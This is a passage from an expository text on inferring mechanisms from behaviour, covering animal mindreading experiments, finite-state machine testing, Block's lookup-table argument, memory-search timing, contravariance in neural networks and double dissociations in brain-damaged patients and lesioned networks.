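Heyes proposed such an experiment in 1998, and Povinelli and Vonk adapted it. A chimpanzee plays with a red bucket and a blue bucket. It can't see when it puts the red one over its head, but it can see through the blue one. The chimpanzee then meets people wearing these buckets and can beg from one of them. The colours must be arbitrary, and the chimpanzee must never have seen anyone wearing the buckets before. If it begs from the person in the blue bucket, it can't be relying on a rule it learned by watching others wear them. Povinelli and Vonk said in 2003 that they would then be "highly confident" that the chimpanzee was representing the person as seeing.

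Vonk and Povinelli reported a pilot version in 2011 and found no evidence of mindreading. But Heyes notes that they tested only two or three chimpanzees, with 16 to 24 trials each, so they could easily have missed an ability that showed up only some of the time.

Researchers in Leipzig ran a larger version in 2015, with mixed results. Their chimpanzees learned from experience whether they could see through an object that looked opaque from where they would later sit. A person then looked at the object from the other side. The chimpanzees did not use their experience in a test of whether they followed the person's gaze, which on its own would have been reported as another failure, but they did use it when they were competing with the person for food.

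Kano and colleagues (2019), in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action in a false-belief test*, adapted a test for 18-month-old infants. In the infant version, one group tried on an opaque blindfold and another tried on one that looked identical but that they could see through. Kano and colleagues gave apes similar experience with a barrier, which was opaque for one group and see-through for the other. The apes then watched a film in which an object was moved while a person was behind a barrier that looked the same. Apes that had experienced the opaque barrier tended to look towards the place where the person had last seen the object, as though they expected the person to search there, but apes that had experienced the see-through barrier did not. Both groups watched the same events, so the difference must have come from what the apes had learned about the barrier.

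### Ravens at a peephole

Ravens hide food and steal from each other's stores, so they have good reason to notice who is watching. In a 2011 experiment by Thomas Bugnyar, described by Heyes, a raven watched a person bury cheese in two places. One competitor was visible during the first burial and another during the second. When the raven later met one of these competitors, it tended to go first to the cheese buried in that competitor's presence. It did not do this if a curtain had blocked the competitor's view of the ground but left the competitor visible through a window.

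Bugnyar concluded that the ravens took account of the competitors' lines of sight. Heyes, who calls this the best experimental work on animal mindreading since 1990, suggests that memory alone could explain the results. Seeing a competitor might remind a raven where food was buried when that competitor was last there. People recall things better when the surroundings match those in which they learned them. In the curtain trials, the competitor appeared in a curtained window at first but not later, so it would have been a weaker reminder.

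An experimenter could easily test her explanation by keeping the curtain but burying the cheese where the competitor can see it. If the ravens are using lines of sight, they should start choosing the matching cheese again, but if the change of surroundings caused their failure, they should still fail. Heyes also recommends replacing the competitors with distinctive objects, and giving the test to pigeons. She uses the term *submentalising* for general processes of attention and memory that can look like mindreading. She thinks researchers neglect these processes because they spend so much effort on imaginary behaviour rules.

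In one human example, people were slower to count all the dots in a picture of a room when a figure in the room faced only some of them. An arrow in place of the figure slowed them just as much, even though an arrow can't see. The figure had probably just directed their attention to one side, although the slowing had seemed to show that they automatically registered what the figure could see.

In 2016 Bugnyar and two colleagues removed the visible competitor. Ravens first learned to look through a peephole into a neighbouring room, then hid food while a loudspeaker in that room played the sounds of other ravens. They guarded their stores as they did when another raven was watching, but only when the peephole was open, although the sounds were the same when it was closed. No other raven was present, so they could not have followed its gaze or been reminded of a hiding place by its appearance.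 The most obvious remaining cue was the open peephole, which they had learned about by using it.

### Objections to the way out

Andrews, in *Chimpanzee Theory of Mind*, argues that the goggles test has the same problem as the tests it was supposed to replace. A chimpanzee wearing the red bucket may find that it bumps into things and cannot pick up what it wants. It could conclude that anyone wearing the red bucket can't do things, including hand over food, and so beg from the person in the blue one. It would be applying its own experience to others without thinking about what they see. Similarly, an animal that gets sick after eating a berry would not need any concept of mental states to expect the berry to make others sick.

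Vonk replied that the opaque bucket would not restrict the chimpanzee's movements, so the animal would have no reason to learn this. Andrews answered that in that case even a mindreader would have no reason to avoid the person in the red bucket. If the chimpanzee can do everything just as well without seeing, it has no reason to think that a person needs to see to hand over food. This does not quite follow, because the chimpanzee could have learned elsewhere that people respond only to gestures they can see. But her main point still holds, since an animal can learn from its own case about abilities as well as experiences.

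Andrews's explanation fits some of the results better than others. A raven that had found food by looking through the peephole might expect another raven behind an open peephole to find food too. The film experiment is harder to explain this way, because an ape that had learned that people behind an opaque barrier can't do things could not predict from this where the person would look afterwards.

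Robert Lurz proposes a rival explanation that fits the film better. Apes may have a concept of opacity that, like their concepts of colour, does not involve the idea of another's seeing. They could learn from their own experience that the barrier is opaque, then apply the rule that people look for a thing where it was when their eyes last had a clear line to it. Roche adds a related possibility, that an animal notices its own mental states but attributes none to others. It might reason directly from "I couldn't see through this" to what another individual will do.

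Heyes accepts that such explanations are coherent but does not find them plausible, because nobody has independent evidence that animals think about opacity in this way. She would take them seriously if their defenders proposed an experiment to test them. Her demand is reasonable, though chimpanzees' different reactions to opaque and transparent barriers give Lurz's proposal some support.

The same objection applies to a standard test of children. A child watches Maxi put chocolate in a box and leave, and then sees Maxi's mother move it to a cupboard. Most four-year-olds correctly say that Maxi will look in the box. Researchers have treated this as evidence that children of that age understand false beliefs, and have since given written versions of the test to language models. Andrews points out that a child could pass without understanding beliefs, by knowing only that people look for things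 where they left them. Adults are still confident that children understand beliefs, partly because children talk about them. She argues that we should not require a single test to settle the question for chimpanzees, since we do not require this for children.

### One concept or many rules

By 2020 Povinelli had become more pessimistic. He now argued that the logical problem affects every experiment in which an animal must predict what others will do, and that passing on the first trial is no better evidence than passing on the twenty-second. He also argued that the competition tests are no better evidence of mindreading than his own chimpanzees' successes and decades of observations of wild chimpanzees, so the tests were either unnecessary or inadequate. This seems too strong, because even if an experiment cannot rule out the complementary rule, it can rule out other explanations that field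 observations leave open, such as that the chimpanzee is reacting to a dominant's movements.

Halina replies that the same logical problem would affect any claim about something unobservable. The philosopher Carl Hempel noticed in 1958 that if a theory uses unobservable entities to connect one set of observations with another, a scientist could always drop the entities and keep a rule that connects the observations directly. Physicists could drop electrons, for example, and keep only rules that predict one instrument reading from another. Hempel did not think that scientists should do this merely because they could. Halina adds that critics of the mindreading hypothesis tend to propose a rule only after an experiment succeeds. She argues that if they intend the rules as a serious hypothesis, they should say in advance which ones chimpanzees have, and give evidence for them.

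Tomasello and Call (2006), in *Do chimpanzees know what others see*, similarly argue that although a different behaviour rule might explain each result, together the rules look like a patchwork, and there is rarely evidence that the animals had the experience needed to learn them. One concept could explain all the results. Suppose a chimpanzee can recognise seeing from five kinds of sign and respond in four ways. Separate rules from each sign to each response would require 20 links, but linking each sign and each response to a concept of seeing would require only nine. Povinelli and Vonk, however, say that a mindreader needs all the categories of behaviour that a behaviour reader has, and ideas about mental states as well. Morgan's canon is little help when the two sides disagree about which explanation is simpler.

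Probability may be a better guide than counting links. Suppose that a chimpanzee without a concept of seeing needs a separate rule for each of five tests, and has an even chance of having learned each rule. Its chance of passing all five is 1/32, or about 0.03. If a chimpanzee with the concept has a 90% chance of passing each test, its chance of passing all five is about 0.59. Five passes would therefore be about 19 times as likely from a chimpanzee with the concept. These figures are invented and assume that the tests are independent, but they show how a series of successes could be evidence for mindreading even though a rule could explain each one.

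The begging tests now matter again, because a chimpanzee using separate rules should pass some tests and fail others. If it passes three particular tests and fails the other two, the probability of that result is still 1/32 with separate rules but only 0.007 with the concept, which favours the rules by about 4 to 1. But if features of the two failed tests would have made even a mindreader fail each one half the time, the same result favours the concept by nearly 6 to 1. How much the later successes show therefore depends partly on why chimpanzees begged from people with buckets on their heads, which is disputed.

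This argument works only against separate rules. One broad rule about clear lines between eyes and objects would cover most of the same tests as a concept of seeing. Halina denies that all the successful experiments share any single observable cue. Some of them depended on what an individual had seen earlier or would be able to see later, but a rule that was abstract enough might cover these cases too.

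Such a rule is not obviously different from a simple form of mindreading. Stephen Butterfill and Ian Apperly propose that an animal could keep track of where another individual last encountered an object, and expect that individual to act as if the object were still there. They call this a *minimal theory of mind*. It would let the animal predict many of the actions that beliefs cause without representing beliefs as such. Heyes finds this the most promising account of what animals might have, but she notes that one could restate its principles as behaviour rules.

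Experimenters may still be able to find the limits of such an ability. An animal that tracks only where others last encountered real objects could predict that a competitor will search in the wrong place, but it could not represent the competitor as believing in an object that never existed.

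## Different mechanisms with the same behaviour: theorems and thought experiments

Povinelli and Vonk argued that a rule about behaviour could match every choice a mindreading chimpanzee would make. Nobody can prove this about chimpanzees, but for simple machines mathematicians can prove when behaviour is enough to identify the mechanism. Edward Moore published the basic results in 1956. He studied *finite-state machines*, which are always in one of a fixed number of internal states. The current state and the input determine the machine's output and its next state. The experimenter can choose the inputs and see the outputs but can't see the states.

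### Testing a closed box

The simplest machine with a light that flashes on every third press of a button has three states, one for each number of presses since the last flash (none, one or two). A machine with enough states could behave the same way for a million presses and then never flash again, so a test of a million presses could not distinguish the two. Lee and Yannakakis point out in *Conformance Testing* that every finite test has this problem, because someone can always build a different machine that gives the same outputs for as long as the test lasts.

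If the experimenter knows that the box has at most three states, five presses are enough. Suppose the results are dark, dark, flash, dark, dark. The box must have been in different states at the first and second presses, because otherwise it would have stayed in one state and never flashed. At the third press it was in its third and last possible state, since the light flashed. The fourth press was dark, so the box had returned to its first or second state. It must have been the first, because from the second state the fifth press would have made it flash. The box therefore has to repeat the same cycle for ever. For a box with at most ten states, 12 presses in the right pattern are always enough.

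This result depends on a bound on the number of states, which soon becomes too large to be useful for complicated systems. Lee and Yannakakis consider an engineer who has a machine's design and wants to check that a closed box matches it. If the box has no more states than the design and a reliable reset button, the length of the test grows with the number of buttons times the cube of the number of states. Each extra state the box might have can multiply that length by the number of buttons. A device with 1,000 on-off switches has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰¹. An experimenter could identify its behaviour in principle, but not in any practical amount of time.

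The proofs also assume that the box can get from any state to any other. Animals break this assumption whenever they learn, because a rat that knows a maze can't go back to not knowing it. Moore described a four-state machine that testing can change in a similar way. For any two of its states, some test can tell them apart, yet no single test can always reveal which state the machine started in. After pressing one button, the experimenter can no longer tell whether it started in state 1 or state 3, and after pressing the other, whether it started in state 1 or state 2. Having two copies of the machine in the same starting state would solve the problem, but experimenters can't copy a trained animal.

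### What identification leaves open

A six-state box that counted to six and flashed on the third and sixth presses would behave exactly like the three-state box. Unlike the practical limit on testing, this one would remain however many times we pressed the button. Mathematicians call such machines *equivalent*. Calude, Calude and Khoussainov (1996), in *Deterministic Automata*, prove that all the smallest machines with a given behaviour are the same apart from the names of their states. Behaviour can therefore show what a machine must keep track of, here the number of presses since the last flash.

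The box's behaviour doesn't show which parts keep track of the presses. The three states could be three positions of a toothed wheel or three settings of two electrical switches. Boxes built in these two ways would behave identically while they worked, but damage could reveal the difference. If the switch that records two presses stuck on, the electrical box might flash at every press, whereas a jammed wheel might stop the other box from flashing at all.

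### Block's lookup table

The boxes in these examples do very little, but Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) makes the same point about intelligent conversation. Block imagined a machine that could pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Beforehand, a huge team of programmers writes out every hour-long conversation in which one side's replies are sensible, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After each further message from the judge, it does the same with the conversations that begin with everything typed so far.

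Block concluded that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever thing it types. He compared it to a person who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. If he is right, no test of conversation can be enough to define intelligence, since whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. Block claimed only that some ways of producing the behaviour don't count as intelligent, and he would still call Martians intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently from ours.

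The obvious objection to Block's machine is that nobody could build it. Block supposed that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 of them, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. He replied that his target was a definition, and a logically possible example is enough to refute a definition. That seems right, but a researcher who wants to know how an actual system works can rule out machines that can't exist. Even a smaller table, with one stored reply to each thing the judge might type, would need 10¹⁵ entries for the judge's first sentence and 10⁹⁰ by the sixth, which is more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

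Anything that can hold a long, sensible conversation on whatever the judge brings up therefore cannot just be looking up whole conversations. It could still combine a smaller table with other shortcuts. Block expected programmers to find ways of saving memory without adding intelligence. They could restrict the test to Basic English, which has 850 words, or combine a small table with the tricks of ELIZA, a 1960s program that picked out keywords and answered with stock phrases. They could also aim to match an ordinary person, who gets bored and loses track, rather than a perfect talker.

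Block also considered a proposal to change the definition so that a system counts as intelligent only if it avoids a search that grows exponentially with the length of the task. He answered that anyone who makes this change concedes his point, because the new definition sets a condition on what happens inside the system.

### Limits on size, time and training

The size argument works for much smaller tasks than conversation. Suppose a program can add any two ten-digit numbers. There are roughly 10²⁰ such pairs, so a table of a trillion sums would cover only about one pair in 100 million. If the program gets even a few randomly chosen sums right, it is almost certainly not relying on that table. A limit on size therefore rules out storing every answer, but it doesn't show which smaller procedure the program uses. The program might add one column at a time and carry to the next, or it might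 use a small table to add three digits at a time and then carry between the groups.

Time limits exclude other procedures. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond, so a person who answers a question in half a second has had time for only a hundred or so neural steps in a row. This counts against longer chains of steps, but not against procedures that carry out millions of steps in parallel. A network's training data can also exclude memorisation, since the network can't have memorised an answer that the data didn't contain. To exclude it, researchers have to know what was in the data and check for near-copies of the answer as well as exact ones.

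Bonard (2024), in *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?*, thinks behaviour can support conclusions about an AI system even if nobody understands how it works. He proposes listing the mental capacities that people need for communication, then giving the AI versions of the experiments psychologists use to test them. Human-like results would be evidence of genuine communication, just as we can know that people communicate even though we don't understand their brains. The comparison is helpful but slightly overstates the similarity, since we know far more about other people than about an AI system.

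Showing how a system does something takes more evidence than showing that it can do it. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, discuss critics who grant that language models behave strikingly like people but deny that this shows how people process sentences. Futrell and Mahowald reply that systems with different designs can arrive at similar internal representations, which make good hypotheses about the brain. The critics could accept this reply, since a good hypothesis still has to be tested.

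### One at a time or all at once

Psychologists studying memory found that two different search procedures can produce exactly the same behaviour. In 1966 Saul Sternberg showed people a short list of digits, followed by a single digit, and timed how long they took to say whether that digit had been on the list. Each extra digit on the list added about 38 milliseconds. Sternberg concluded that people check the items one after another. But James Townsend showed in the early 1970s that checking all the items at once can take exactly as long.

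Suppose one check takes 40 milliseconds on average, and its chance of finishing in the next millisecond is the same however long it has already run (an exponential distribution). Checking four items one after another then takes 4 × 40, or 160 milliseconds on average.

Now suppose that all four checks start together and share the same total capacity. Each runs at a quarter of full speed, so it would take 160 milliseconds on average. With four running, the first finishes after an average of 160/4, or 40 milliseconds. The other three then share its capacity. Each now needs another 120 milliseconds on average, so the next finishes after 120/3, or 40 again. The last two waits are 80/2 and 40/1. The average total is therefore 160 milliseconds, and because each wait has the same distribution as a single check at full speed, the whole distribution of total times is also the same.

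| Items | One after another | All at once, shared capacity | All at once, full speed each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 ms | 40 ms | 40 ms |
| 2 | 80 ms | 80 ms | 60 ms |
| 4 | 160 ms | 160 ms | 83 ms |
| 8 | 320 ms | 320 ms | 109 ms |

Sternberg's straight line is good evidence against the search in the last column, in which each check runs at full speed regardless of the others, but it does not favour one-at-a-time checking over simultaneous checks that share capacity.

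Total times can't distinguish the two searches, however many the experimenter collects, so the experimenter has to measure something else, such as when each item is finished. If every check took 40 milliseconds of work, both searches would take 160 milliseconds in total, but the one-at-a-time search would finish its first item at 40 milliseconds and the shared search would finish all four together at 160. This difference disappears if the checks vary in the way described above and the one-at-a-time search takes the items in random order. The experimenter would then need evidence from inside the brain, or a way to affect one of the searches and not the other.

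One possible test is to make particular items harder to check. Suppose two items take 40 milliseconds each to check, and blurring either one adds 30 milliseconds of work. A one-at-a-time search takes 80 milliseconds with neither blurred, 110 with one blurred and 140 with both. If both checks run at once and at full speed, the times are 40, 70 and 70, because the two delays overlap. But if the checks run at once and share a fixed capacity, the times can again be 80, 110 and 140. As long as no capacity is wasted, the order of the work doesn't affect when the last check ends.

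### Delays that add up

The blurred items illustrate a way of inferring mental steps from response times. It goes back to the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders in the 1860s, and Sternberg developed it into the *additive factors method*. An experimenter varies two features of a task. If one change slows people by 50 milliseconds, the other by 80, and both together by 130, the experimenter concludes that the two features affect separate stages of processing. If they affected the same stage, the combined delay would probably differ from the sum.

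Tom Stafford and his colleagues found this pattern in the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of the ink that a word is printed in. Paler ink slowed people down, and so did a word that named a different colour, but neither delay depended on the other. *It isn't simple to infer cognitive modules from behaviour* (2012) describes how Stafford and Kevin Gurney then tested the method itself. They built versions of a well-known computer model of the task, some with separate stages and others in which information flowed continuously, so they knew which ones had stages. Both kinds could produce delays that added up and delays that didn't, without any change to their basic structure.

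Stafford calls it a logical fallacy to infer separate stages from additive delays, because other mechanisms can produce additive delays too. He is right if the inference is meant as a proof. Additive delays could still be evidence for stages if models with stages produced them much more often than models without, but his demonstration doesn't settle how often each kind would. Anyone using the method has to make that comparison, or follow the psychologist Richard Henson's advice and add other constraints, such as brain imaging.

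### Looking for signatures

Each of these cases involved only one or two measurements, so they don't show that behaviour is useless as evidence about procedures. A subject's errors and limits can supply many more measurements, and Alex Taylor and colleagues based *signature testing*, which they proposed in 2022, on this idea.

Different mechanisms can produce the same judgements of quantity. Many animals, and people who have no time to count, seem to compare quantities by ratio, so they find 8 against 16 easier than 14 against 16. People can also keep track of about three or four separate objects at once, but not more, whatever the ratio. An animal that really counted should manage all of these comparisons. Some horses chose three apples over two but not six over four. The ratio is the same in both cases, so a pure sense of ratio can't easily explain the difference, but a limit on tracking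 objects can. The evidence from horses conflicts, but we learn more about the possible mechanism from this failure than from the successes.

How well a behavioural signature identifies a mechanism depends on how completely we know the procedures that would produce it. Sternberg's finding that response time rose by 38 milliseconds per item seemed to show a one-at-a-time search, until Townsend found another procedure that would produce the same result. Imitation causes a further difficulty, because a network trained on records of human choices may reproduce the errors in those records even if it doesn't make choices the way people do.

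### Do harder tasks leave fewer solutions?

Researchers can also rule out possible mechanisms by making the task harder. Block's table could pass a test of two or three sentences but not one that lasted an hour. Cao and Yamins (2021) developed this idea into the *contravariance principle* in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*. A system of a given size has fewer ways to do a harder task, so two systems that both succeed at a hard task are more likely to have similar mechanisms.

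The principle would explain why the activity of units in networks trained to recognise objects in photographs can predict the activity of cells in the visual system, even though the training used no data from brains. Networks that recognise objects better have tended to give better predictions. Early layers match early visual areas best, and later layers match later ones. Some units in the early layers even respond to striped patches at particular angles, as many cells in the primary visual cortex do.

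In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) mathematically define a hard task and count its solutions for one type of network, which Cao and Yamins had not done. They call two networks *weakly* aligned if one's activity can be calculated from weighted sums of the other's, and *strongly* aligned if individual units correspond, apart from differences of order and scale. They prove that if two networks are weakly aligned in two neighbouring layers, the units needed for the task must also correspond one to one. In many networks, a unit stays at zero until its input passes a threshold, which puts a sharp bend in its response. A weighted sum can't smooth out that bend, so the bends must occur in the same places for the next layers to match.

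Yamins and Nayebi measure a task's difficulty by *m*, the smallest number of such units that a layer needs to perform it. If the layer has *d* units, at least a fraction *m*/*d* of them must have a counterpart in the other network. A second set of theorems shows that, for the smallest networks that can do a hard enough task, weak alignment in the last layer spreads back through all earlier layers. They conclude that similarity between brains and trained networks is probably inevitable.

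That conclusion depends heavily on the networks being little larger than the task requires. If a task needs 80 units and the layer has 100, at least 80% of them must match. If the layer has 1,000, the theorem guarantees a match for only 8%. The same limit applies to Moore's boxes, because only the smallest machine with a given behaviour is unique. Brains and trained networks are unlikely to be the smallest possible. Animals often survive some brain damage with little visible loss, and engineers can delete many of a trained network's weights without much effect on performance. Researchers have also found trained networks that solve the same task by different procedures.

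The match with the brain is also weaker evidence for the principle than it first appears. Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge that untrained networks with random weights often predict brain activity well above chance, though usually less well than trained ones. Some of the similarity must therefore come from the way engineers arrange the units. Their better argument is that the order of the layers matches the order of the brain areas, which would be hard to explain if a large network could predict any brain data just by having many units.

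Ruling out some solutions may still leave several. A computer can put a list of names in alphabetical order by merge sort, which sorts small groups and then combines them, or by heap sort, which repeatedly picks out the name that comes last among those left. Longer lists rule out lookup tables and slow methods, but both of these methods are quick enough to sort a million names, and they produce the same alphabetical list. An observer could tell them apart by including several people with the same name and checking the order of those people afterwards, since standard merge sort keeps their original order and heap sort may change it.

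## Double dissociations after brain damage

An engineer can find out how a counting box works by breaking part of it. Psychologists may not do this to people's brains, but some people have brain damage from injuries, strokes or surgery. *Cognitive neuropsychology* uses what these patients can and can't still do to work out how the healthy mind is organised.

In the 1950s a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes from a patient known as HM. Afterwards HM could not form long-term memories of new events, but he could still repeat six digits he had just heard. This is a *single dissociation*, in which damage impairs one ability and spares another. A patient known as KF showed the opposite pattern after a severe head injury, and two opposite single dissociations like these are called a *double dissociation*. When KF was given two digits, he could recall only the first, but he learned new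 pairs of words normally.

The philosopher Martin Davies discusses these two patients in *Double Dissociation*, and Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* gives scores for four patients with reading disorders. Some of the scores are for irregular words such as *pint*, which does not rhyme with *mint*, and nonwords such as *slint*, which readers have never seen and must work out from the letters.

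| Patient | Better ability | Worse ability |
|---|---|---|
| HM | Repeating digits: six forwards, five backwards | Remembering new events: severely impaired |
| KF | Learning word pairs: normal | Repeating digits: only the first of two |
| KT | Regular words and nonwords: 100% | Irregular words: 47% |
| WB | Real words: 90% | Nonwords: failed even the simplest |
| PW | Concrete words: 67% | Abstract words: 13% |
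| CAV | Abstract words: 55% | Concrete words: 36% |

Researchers have traditionally concluded from each pair that the two abilities depend on separate *modules*, parts of the mind that work fairly independently, so that one can fail while the other still works.

### Why one patient is seldom enough

In 1930 the psychologist Karl Lashley reported that rats ran a complex maze much worse after he destroyed more than 15% of the cortex, whichever part he chose. They could still run a simpler maze after losing as much as 50%. This result doesn't show that rats have a separate system for simple mazes, because the complex maze may just need more of the same cortex.

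Suppose tasks A and B draw on the same resource, and A needs 30% of the resource's normal capacity while B needs 70%. Damage that leaves 50% will impair B and spare A. The psychologist Tim Shallice calls this a *resource artefact*, because it looks like evidence for two systems when there is only one.

The opposite pattern seems impossible on this account, because damage that spoils A must leave less than 30% of the resource, which is too little for B as well. So if one patient has lost only B and another only A, a difference in difficulty can't explain both. Hans-Lukas Teuber, who introduced the term "double dissociation" in 1955, called it "what is needed for conclusive proof". He also required the two patients to have damage in different places, but cognitive neuropsychologists later dropped this condition.

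A single dissociation can still be strong evidence against a theory that rules it out. When Elizabeth Warrington first described KF, Shallice told her that such a patient was "theoretically impossible". The leading theory held that information reached long-term memory only through short-term memory, so a patient who had lost short-term memory should have lost long-term memory too. KF did not fit that theory, although HM did. Another patient, GR, was a problem for the theory that readers must turn print into sound before they can understand it. He read *guilty* as "hangman", which is related in meaning but has none of the right sounds. Each case conflicted with a specific prediction, so a second patient with the opposite deficit was not essential.

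### Opposite deficits from one system

The argument about 30% and 70% assumes that performance on each task is either intact or lost. Performance usually declines more gradually, and it can decline at different rates on two tasks. In the invented example below, both tasks depend on one resource. Performance on task A stays intact under mild damage and then drops sharply, while performance on task B declines steadily.

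| Patient | Resource left | Score on A | Score on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 95% | 70% |
| 2 | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| 3 | 30% | 5% | 30% |

Patient 1 scores 25 points higher on A than on B, and patient 3 scores 25 points higher on B than on A. Patient 1 outscores patient 3 on both tasks, even though their opposite patterns look like a double dissociation. Shallice therefore recommends comparing the patients with each other on each task. If one patient does better on A and the other does better on B, different amounts of damage to a single resource cannot explain the result, as long as having less of the resource never improves performance. PW and CAV pass this stricter test, because PW read more of the concrete words and CAV read more of the abstract ones.

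The stricter test compares different people, who may not have been alike before their injuries. Suppose someone has practised B for so many years that it needs only 20% of the resource, while A still needs 30%. Damage that leaves 25% will impair A and spare B. This person and an ordinary patient who has 50% left and has lost only B together show a double dissociation within one system. Cognitive neuropsychologists assume that all healthy people have the same modules, but those modules may not be equally efficient in everyone.

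Patients may also compensate for their injuries in different ways. Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, compares writing on a blackboard with picking fruit. People normally stand up and use their right hand for both. Someone with an injured right hand can pick fruit with the left but can hardly write. Someone with injured legs can write sitting down but can't reach the fruit. The tasks differ only in which injuries people can compensate for, but an observer who saw only the results might conclude that they normally use different parts of the body.

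Damage can also increase a quantity that matters, instead of always reducing it. Ganis and Chater (1991), in *Can Double Dissociation Uncover the Modularity of Cognitive Processes?*, built a neural network that drew either a spiral or a loop. It calculated each new value *x* from the two before it:

*x*(*n* + 1) = *λx*(*n*)(1 − *x*(*n* − 1))

Plotting each value against the previous one gives a spiral if the feedback setting *λ* is below 2 and a loop if it is above 2. Suppose the network normally uses 1.95 for spirals and 2.05 for loops. If damage removes more excitatory than inhibitory connections and cuts the feedback by 5%, the loop setting falls to about 1.95, and the network can draw only spirals. If damage removes more inhibitory connections and raises the feedback by 5%, the spiral setting rises to about 2.05, and the network can draw only loops. Neither shape has its own module, because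 every unit takes part in drawing both.

### State-trace analysis

*State-trace analysis*, which the psychologist Donald Bamber introduced in 1979, tests whether a single underlying variable can explain scores on two tasks. The experimenter plots scores on one task against scores on the other, with one point for each patient, group or condition. If one variable determines both scores, and both rise as it increases, the points must lie on a single rising curve.

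The three patients in the last table pass this test. With A on the horizontal axis and B on the vertical, they lie at (95, 70), (80, 50) and (5, 30), and each patient who does better on A also does better on B. The curve's odd shape doesn't matter because the method uses only the order of the scores. An experimenter can therefore apply it without knowing how performance depends on the resource.

A fourth patient might score 50% on A and 80% on B. This patient would do worse than patient 2 on A but better on B, so no rising curve could pass through both points. A falling curve could, and a single variable would produce one if it helped one task and harmed the other, as the feedback setting does with loops and spirals. John Dunn and Kim Kirsner pointed out in 1988 that a double dissociation alone does not rule this out. They recommended looking for a *reversed association*, in which the two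 scores change in the same direction between some conditions and in opposite directions between others. The four patients show this pattern, since their scores on B, in order of their scores on A, are 30, 80, 50 and 70. No curve that only rises or only falls can fit these scores.

If the points depart from a single curve by more than measurement error could explain, the patients must differ in at least two ways. This does not show that there are two modules, because the second difference might be how much a patient had practised B before the injury, or what kind of damage the same system had suffered. Two modules could also produce points close to a single curve if they lie side by side in the brain and usually suffer the same amount of damage.

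### Damaging small networks

Researchers can test these possibilities more directly in artificial neural networks, because they can train a network, damage it, restore it and damage it again. They now also switch off parts of large language models. *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks* (Bullinaria and Chater, 1993) describes a network with eight inputs, eight outputs and 16 *hidden units*, the units between input and output. The network learned to copy strings of eight binary digits, but to reverse the last three digits if the first four were all the same. The main rule applied to 224 patterns and the exception, or sub-rule, to 32.

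The researchers removed single units and connections, and also altered all the weights at once. These are the largest dissociations they found in a typical network:

| Damage | Errors on rule patterns | Errors on sub-rule patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking all weights by the same factor | 0.0% | 96.9% |
| Rescaling weights at random | 37.1% | 100.0% |
| Adding noise to weights | 21.4% | 84.4% |
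| Removing one hidden unit | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| Removing another hidden unit | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Removing one input connection | 0.4% | 50.0% |
| Removing another input connection | 41.5% | 0.0% |

Removing one connection mostly spoiled the exception and removing another spoiled only the rule, although nobody had designed separate parts for them. Bullinaria and Chater called dissociations "surprisingly common". They also looked for them in 10,000 networks or tests with random weights, which had learned nothing. A standard statistical test should have given a probability below 1 in 10,000 about once, but it did so 85 times. Much of the excess probably arose because the test treats errors as independent, while one faulty output can spoil many similar patterns together. On a different task, the researchers found fewer dissociations than expected from the test, so the frequency depended heavily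 on the task.

Bullinaria and Chater concluded that a double dissociation is evidence like any other and has no "specially decisive importance". Their network had only about twice as many hidden units as it needed, so single units had more influence than single neurons are likely to have in a brain. Altering all the weights together never produced the opposite deficit.

Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005), in *Functional localization and double dissociations*, used the same task to compare the effects of damage with what the hidden units had learned to do. They trained 20 networks and removed each hidden unit in turn. On average, about five of the 16 removals in a network harmed performance on the sub-rule more, four harmed performance on the rule more, and the rest harmed both about equally or had no effect. In a network they examined closely, the units whose loss did more harm to the sub-rule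 responded to the sub-rule patterns, so the behavioural effects of damage correctly indicated what those units had learned.

Inferring a unit's function from the effects of removing it was less reliable in a second network, which learned to judge four types of logical argument. Removing one hidden unit ruined the network's performance only on arguments with "if … then", although the unit also responded to arguments with "not both … and". Other units could apparently handle those without it, so the network's errors did not reveal this second role.

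### Abstract and concrete words

In 1995 the psychologist David Plaut used a larger model to explain patients like PW and CAV. The model learned to read 40 words by turning their letters into patterns of meaning and those patterns into sounds. The letters first produced a rough version of the meaning. Connections between the meaning units and a group of "clean-up" units then improved it. Concrete words had more features in their meaning patterns, and the network relied more on clean-up to complete them.

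According to Davies, removing 20% of the connections from the letters to the hidden units severely impaired the reading of abstract words but affected concrete words less. Removing 70% of the clean-up connections from the meaning units had the reverse effect. Plaut called this a double dissociation without modularity because both sets of connections helped with both kinds of word.

Bullinaria thinks this is mainly a disagreement about the word "module". The double dissociation supported the conclusion that the network had two parts that contributed differently to the two kinds of word. It would have been a mistake to infer from the deficits that one part was reserved for abstract words, because the network had no such part.

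Different random lesions in the same place could also cause opposite deficits, which is harder to reconcile with either conclusion. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, describe this result and look for it in a simpler network, with no hidden or clean-up units. They trained ten versions on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10% and 80% of one set of connections. Damage to the connections between letters and meanings usually hurt abstract words more, but at every level of damage it hurt concrete words more in some copies. Damage to the connections among the meaning units disproportionately hurt only concrete words.

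Malharin and colleagues count the first result as a double dissociation because the usual logic requires only one case in each direction. This is a fair criticism of that logic, but their cases are less striking than the best patient cases. They measured how far the network's output was from the correct meaning, and counted a copy as having a deficit for concrete words if that distance was larger for concrete words than for abstract ones, so many of the differences could be too small to interest a neurologist.

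### Extreme cases

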